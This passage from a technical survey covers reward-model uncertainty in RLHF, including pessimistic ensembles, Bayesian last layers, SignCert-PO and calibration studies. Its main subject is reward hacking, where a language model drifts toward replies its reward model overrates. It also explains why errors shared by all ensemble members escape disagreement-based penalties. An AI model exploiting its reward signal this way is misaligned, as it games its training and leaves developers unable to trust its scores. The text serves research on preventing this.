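A mentor reduces this loss by trying things the agent would not, but mentors are expensive. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor but may abstain when a situation looks unfamiliar. If situations keep coming from one fixed distribution, the agent's average shortfall shrinks towards zero. If every situation is far from what it knows, the agent has no safe way to explore, and no such guarantee is possible. The bound on the shortfall also grows exponentially with the number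 of features that describe a situation, so it is mainly useful when there are few.

Sometimes the designer can bring the missing situations into training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) considers agents that learn a proxy goal because it rarely differs from the true goal during training. Maximising expected reward on a fixed set of training situations can leave this error uncorrected. Training on the situations with the highest regret is provably robust under ideal conditions. It also did better in experiments, though it didn't always prevent the problem. The method requires the designer to know the true reward in those situations, but the travel assistant doesn't know it.

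Suppose, however, that the assistant can ask "Do you like night travel?" before booking, and that the user truthfully says yes if v is above 0. The assistant would then book D after a "yes" and A after a "no". The table shows the value of the question under three decision rules.

| Decision rule | Without asking | After asking | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward, uniform belief | 8.5 | 10.5 | 2 |
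| Gamma-maximin, any distribution for v | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Minimax regret | Regret of 10 | Regret of at most 2 | 8 |

Under gamma-maximin, the question has no value because, in the worst case, the user says no and the assistant books A, as it would have done anyway. If asking takes even a little of the user's time, an assistant that follows this rule will never find out that the user loves night trains. Under minimax regret, which would have the assistant book D without asking, the question has a high value. A designer can therefore use minimax regret to decide what to ask, and the more cautious gamma-maximin for bookings the assistant must make without an answer.

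## Reward models for language models

A developer who trains a language model on human preferences has the travel assistant's problem on a much larger scale. The reward function has to score every possible reply to every possible prompt, and the evidence is a limited number of comparisons. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Generate two replies to each of many prompts and ask people which reply they prefer.
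2. Train a reward model, a network that gives each reply a score r, so that the logistic formula with β = 1 makes people's answers as probable as possible.
3. Train the language model to write replies with high scores, with a penalty for moving away from its starting version.

If c is the size of the penalty, step 3 maximises

E[r] − c × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The ideal solution multiplies the starting model's probability for each reply by e^(r/c) and rescales the results to sum to one. A simpler alternative to step 3, called best-of-N, generates N replies and returns the one with the highest score.

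The reward model is a single estimate, and step 3 magnifies its errors. If it overrates a reply by 2, the ideal solution multiplies that reply's odds by an extra e^(2/c), which is about 7 when c = 1 and about 22,000 when c = 0.2. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that the gap between training on the true reward and training on an estimate grows exponentially with the error and with 1/c. Training therefore shifts the model toward replies whose scores are too high, a problem called reward hacking.

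Measuring reward hacking requires a true reward to compare against. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced a setup in which a larger "gold" reward model, used in place of people, labels the comparisons that train a smaller reward model and scores the final replies. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used this setup to train a small language model to summarise Reddit posts. The share of its summaries that the gold model scored above human-written ones peaked at about 56% during training and ended at 21%, while the small reward model's scores kept rising. By the end, the small reward model was little better than chance at ranking pairs of the language model's new summaries.

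The comparisons in step 1 covered replies from the starting model, but step 3 trains the language model to give different ones. Reward hacking is thus an example of what can happen in situations the answers never covered, except that here the training process itself pushes the model towards them.

### Turning uncertainty into a lower score

A posterior over reward functions doesn't solve this problem by itself. If the developer replaces each score with its posterior mean, step 3 again maximises a single reward function. Most remedies therefore use pessimism, which lowers a reply's score when the reward is uncertain.

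Developers most commonly represent the uncertainty with an ensemble. They train several reward models from different random starting points, hoping the models will disagree about unfamiliar replies. In a 2024 paper, Thomas Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the models' scores: the average, the minimum, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Using the minimum treats the ensemble as a feasible set, because the result doesn't depend on how many members gave the lowest score. Using either of the other two treats the ensemble as a sample from a posterior.

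Taking the minimum for each reply separately is more cautious than maximin over reward functions. Suppose one reward function in the set scores reply X at 8 and reply Y at 2, and another does the reverse. A language model that gives each reply half the time averages 5 under either reward function, so its worst-case average is 5. Taking the minimum for each reply before averaging gives 2.

The members' scores also need a common zero. Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so two members can agree about every pair and still differ by 5 on every reply. The variance would then indicate uncertainty even though the members agree, and the minimum would always come from the same member. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, prevents this with a training penalty that keeps each member's scores centred on zero.

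Other set-based methods start from one reward model. Its score is usually a weighted sum w · h, where h is the list of features the network computes for a reply and w is the last layer of weights. AdvPO, by Zhang and colleagues (2024), uses the reward model's training data to build a confidence region around the model and optimises a pessimistic reward within that region. SignCert-PO, by Ono and colleagues, allows every w in a ball of fixed radius around the trained weights.

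The probabilistic counterpart is a Bayesian last layer, which puts a Gaussian posterior on w. The standard deviation of a reply's score is then

√(hᵀ H⁻¹ h), where H = λI + Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ

The sum runs over the comparisons. In each one, d is the difference between the two replies' features, and p is the probability the reward model assigns to the person's answer. The constant λ sets how strongly the prior holds the weights near zero. If the replies never differed in some feature, the comparisons add nothing to H in that direction, and the variance of that weight stays at its prior value of 1/λ. Similarly, questions about daytime trips left the assistant's belief about v unchanged.

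*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) trains the reward model in the ordinary way, then adds a posterior over the roughly 512 parameters of its last layer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) treats both the last-layer weights and the features as random.

Researchers have applied pessimism at different stages. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies it in best-of-N sampling, subtracting a multiple of an uncertainty estimate from each reply's score before choosing one. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, learn a distribution of rewards and optimise the average of its lower tail. Their prior treats comparisons as votes, so a behaviour that won 3 of 4 comparisons has a wider distribution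 than one that won 300 of 400. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, found that replies that exploit the reward model are outliers in its internal representation. They penalise distance from the starting model's replies and show that this penalty is equivalent to a pessimistic objective.

### One formula for the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty

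Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that Coste's three rules are versions of one formula. Let p be the posterior distribution of a single reply's reward. An imagined adversary may replace p with any distribution Q, at a cost of b times the KL divergence between them. The reply's effective reward is

min over Q of { E_Q[r] + b × KL(Q ‖ p) }

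To find the minimum, let Z = E_p[e^(−r/b)] and define a tilted distribution that gives more weight to low rewards:

Q*(r) = p(r) e^(−r/b) / Z

Writing out KL(Q ‖ Q*) and rearranging gives, for every Q,

E_Q[r] + b × KL(Q ‖ p) = b × KL(Q ‖ Q*) − b log Z

Only the first term on the right depends on Q. It is never negative, and it is zero when Q = Q*. The effective reward is therefore

−b log E_p[e^(−r/b)]

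When b is large, the adversary can't afford to move far from p, and the effective reward approaches the mean. As b shrinks towards zero, Q* puts all its weight on the lowest reward that p allows, and the effective reward approaches the minimum. If p is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², then E_p[e^(−r/b)] = e^(−μ/b + σ²/(2b²)), so the effective reward is exactly

μ − σ²/(2b)

This is the variance penalty, with a multiplier of 1/(2b). The formula resembles Gamma-maximin over a credal set centred on p, except that a penalty for moving away from p replaces the set's fixed boundary.

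Hahami and colleagues illustrate the formula with a ten-member ensemble in which eight members give a suspect reply a high score and two give it a low one. Suppose the eight score it 10 and the two score it 0, so the mean is 8 and the variance is 16. If all ten members score a plain alternative reply 6, its effective reward is 6 for every b.

| Cost b | Weight of the two objectors under Q* | Effective reward of the suspect reply | Mean minus variance/(2b) |
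|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22% | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10 | 40% | 7.05 | 7.20 |
| 5 | 65% | 5.88 | 6.40 |
| 2 | 97% | 3.17 | 4.00 |
| 1 | above 99.9% | 1.61 | 0 |
| 0.5 | above 99.9% | 0.80 | −8 |

The exact formula favours the plain reply when b is below about 5.3, but the variance penalty does so only when b is below 4. Between these values, the variance penalty is not cautious enough, because it treats the scores as if they were spread evenly around the mean, when in fact the extreme scores are all low. When b is below 1, it is too cautious and gives the reply a lower value than any member did.

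Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, because a few members give little information about the shape of a distribution. Even the variance is hard to estimate, with a typical error of about 71% for five members. They also suggest setting b equal to the training penalty c, so that there is one fewer number to choose, although they acknowledge that the two penalties serve different purposes.

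The same posterior can also give an optimistic value. Hahami and colleagues derive a second formula, b log E_p[e^(r/b)], from a model in which the probability that a reply counts as optimal rises exponentially with its reward. At b = 5, this formula gives the suspect reply a value of 9.05. The developer can therefore get 5.88, 8 or 9.05 from the same distribution, depending on whether they use the cautious formula, the mean or the optimistic formula.

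The adversary can only choose among rewards that are possible under the posterior, because the KL penalty is infinite for any other. If all ten members score a bad reply at 10, its effective reward is 10 for every b. Epsilon-contamination could add a reward of 0 that no member assigned, but if 0 is possible for every reply, it multiplies all the scores by the same 1 − ε, and the bad reply still scores higher than the plain one. A more cautious rule doesn't help unless something distinguishes the bad reply from the good ones.

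### Errors that every member shares

Coste and colleagues found that pessimistic ensembles reduced reward hacking. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reached a similar conclusion at about the same time, but also found that an ensemble doesn't eliminate it, because a language model can exploit mistakes that all the members make. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), Eisenstein's team also found that ensembles helped more when their members already differed before learning from the preference data, but even then some failures appeared in every member.

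Afrin and Shihab analyse why shared errors go unnoticed. Suppose each of J members makes errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ. Then

variance of the average score's error = σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

expected disagreement between members = σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

With ten members and ρ = 0.5, the error variance is 0.55σ², about the same as with 1.8 independent members. Adding more members with the same correlation could not reduce it below the error variance of two independent members. If ρ rises to 0.9, the error variance rises to 0.91σ² and the disagreement falls from 0.45σ² to 0.09σ². A penalty based on disagreement therefore gets weaker as the shared error gets larger.

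Searching through more replies increases the damage. Let v be the variance of the average score's error. If the errors have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, best-of-N overrates its chosen reply by at most √(2v log N) on average, not counting any error shared by all replies to the prompt. With σ = 1, ten members and ρ = 0.5, this limit is 1.6 for 10 replies and 2.8 for 1,000. If the members were independent, it would be 0.7 and 1.2.

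Afrin and Shihab also prove that a shared error can't be detected from the members' scores alone. If a reply were worth 3 less and every member overrated it by 3 more, every score would be unchanged. This is another case of partial identification, and it affects a posterior built from the ensemble as much as it affects a set. Monteiro Paes and colleagues reach the compatible result that adding members with unbiased errors brings training closer to what the true reward would produce, but that reward hacking persists if the members share their errors.

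Finding an error that all members of an ensemble share requires evidence from outside the ensemble. A single stronger judge isn't enough, because random errors in its scores look the same as shared errors. Two outside judges can separate the two kinds of error if their mistakes are independent of each other and of the ensemble's. Afrin and Shihab therefore suggest combining different kinds of judge, such as an exact automatic check and another model.

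### A parameter ball in practice

SignCert-PO addresses errors that reverse the direction of training. In the version that Ono and colleagues test, the program generates eight replies to each prompt and calculates each reply's advantage A, its score minus the group's average. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The smallest change in the last-layer weights that can reverse the sign of A is

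Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

where h̄ is the group's average feature list. If the ball has radius ε, the method replaces the advantage with its worst case over the ball:

A × (1 − ε/Δ)

For example, a reply with an advantage of 2 whose features lie at a distance of 4 from the average has Δ = 0.5. With ε = 0.25, its advantage falls to 1. With ε = 1, it falls to −2, so training makes the reply less likely. The developer chooses what share of the advantages should change sign, and the program adjusts ε to match. Ono and colleagues tried shares from 10% to 50%.

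This method uses a separate worst-case w for each reply, just as taking an ensemble's minimum reply by reply can use a different model for each. Ono and colleagues considered using a single worst-case w for all replies, which would be closer to true maximin. They show that it would add the same correction to the training of every reply, whether or not that reply's score was reliable.

The experiments compared SignCert-PO with ordinary training and three earlier methods. One of the earlier methods, BSPO, discourages replies that the starting model would be very unlikely to give. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the final replies to reference replies in three of the six settings.

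| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 3 | 15.7% | 27.3% | 37.8% |
| Ordinary training | 21.0% | 66.9% | 26.9% |
| Three-member ensemble with a disagreement penalty | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.3% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 31.3% |
| AdvPO (confidence region) | 47.0% | 58.1% | 36.0% |
| SignCert-PO (parameter ball) | 60.0% | 66.0% | 48.6% |

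SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six settings, although some of its leads were small. When Qwen2.5 3B wrote the summaries, for example, its win rate was 91.2%, compared with 89.9% for ordinary training. When Qwen2.5 1.5B wrote them, SignCert-PO did no better than ordinary training, and BSPO beat it by 12 points. Ono and colleagues tuned every method by its win rate on the evaluation prompts, which probably inflated all of the win rates. A judge from an unrelated model family gave lower win rates for the Pythia 1B summaries but ranked the methods in the same order.

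The ensemble's failure on the Pythia 1B summaries is surprising because Coste and colleagues had found that this kind of penalty helped. Its members were smaller than the other methods' reward models, but an ensemble of three full-sized members did no better, at 5.9%. By the formula Hahami and colleagues use, a variance estimated from three members typically has an error of about 100%. The members may also have shared errors, but Ono and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the failure.

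Most of SignCert-PO's gain on this task came from discounting replies whose scores were close to the group's average. A version that used only the size of the advantage and ignored the distance between features reached 54.3%. With SignCert-PO, quality still collapsed without a large enough penalty for moving away from the starting model. Retraining the reward model at intervals, so that it kept up with the language model's changing replies, raised ordinary training from 21.0% to 57.6%. Adding SignCert-PO to the retraining raised this to 62.3%.

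Ono and colleagues also compare the ball with a Gaussian posterior on w mathematically. Under the posterior, a reply's advantage is Gaussian with mean A and a standard deviation of

s = √((h − h̄)ᵀ H⁻¹ (h − h̄))

The ordinary training update uses only the mean advantage A. The ratio z = |A|/s, where s is the advantage's posterior standard deviation, determines the probability that the advantage has the wrong sign, which is 16% at z = 1 and 2% at z = 2. If an ellipsoid shaped by H replaces the ball, the smallest radius at which the advantage can change sign is exactly z. The worst case over the ellipsoid and the posterior probability of a wrong sign therefore rank replies by reliability in the same order.

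The ball treats every direction as equally uncertain, whereas the ellipsoid is narrower in directions where the comparisons were informative. In principle this should make the ellipsoid more accurate, but calculating H requires the reward model's training data, which developers using someone else's reward model may not have. Ono and colleagues report no experiment with the posterior version, so their results don't show whether the ball or the posterior works better.

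### Whether the uncertainty estimates are accurate

Pessimism works only if the reward model is most uncertain where it is most likely to be wrong. *RewardUQ* tests uncertainty estimates without using them to train a language model. It compares four methods: 20 small networks that share one frozen language model, eight lightly fine-tuned copies of a language model, a language model with parts of its last layer randomly switched off, and a Bayesian last layer. It trains all four on public preference data and tests them on pairs of replies from RewardBench, a standard test set.

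A method is well calibrated if the replies it gives a 70% chance of being preferred win about 70% of their comparisons. At the two model sizes that *RewardUQ* examines most closely, predicted and actual frequencies differed by less than 10 percentage points on average for all four methods. The Bayesian last layer ranked highest in most settings but fell behind the 20 small networks on one of the three training datasets. The size of the language model and its earlier training mattered most, and methods that kept the language model frozen benefited greatly if it had already been trained as a reward model.

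*RewardUQ* also turns each estimate into an interval around the score and counts a judgement as confident only when the two replies' intervals don't overlap. In the same two model sizes, actual frequencies exceeded the resulting upper limits by less than 1 percentage point on average. This standard is easy to meet, since limits of 0% and 100% would never be wrong. *RewardUQ* therefore ranks the methods by a metric that rewards confident correct judgements and penalises confident mistakes. The ranking also depends on how wide the intervals are set. They extend two standard deviations from the mean for the 20 small networks but only half of one for the Bayesian last layer.

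These results cover existing replies that were not selected to fool the reward models under test. Calibration on such replies may not last once step 3 begins, since the reward model in the summary experiment became less accurate as the language model changed.

No study appears to have compared a true credal set of reward functions with a single posterior when both use the same amount of computation. The closest work addresses other problems. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) uses an ensemble to define a credal set over the possible answers to a question, and its system commits to an answer only if no distribution in the set favours another. Aryal and colleagues' infra-Bayesian agents plan with lower expectations, but they observe their rewards directly.

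A fair comparison could use the same ten reward models for both representations. The posterior would give each model a weight of one tenth, while the credal set might let the combined weight of the two models that score the suspect reply low vary from 10% to 50%. The suspect reply's lowest expected score would be 5, so Gamma-maximin would favor the plain reply, which scores 6, whereas maximizing the posterior mean would favor the suspect one. But the same posterior with a variance penalty at b = 2 would also favor the plain reply. The experiment would therefore have to use decision rules that are equally cautious and need the same amount of computing.
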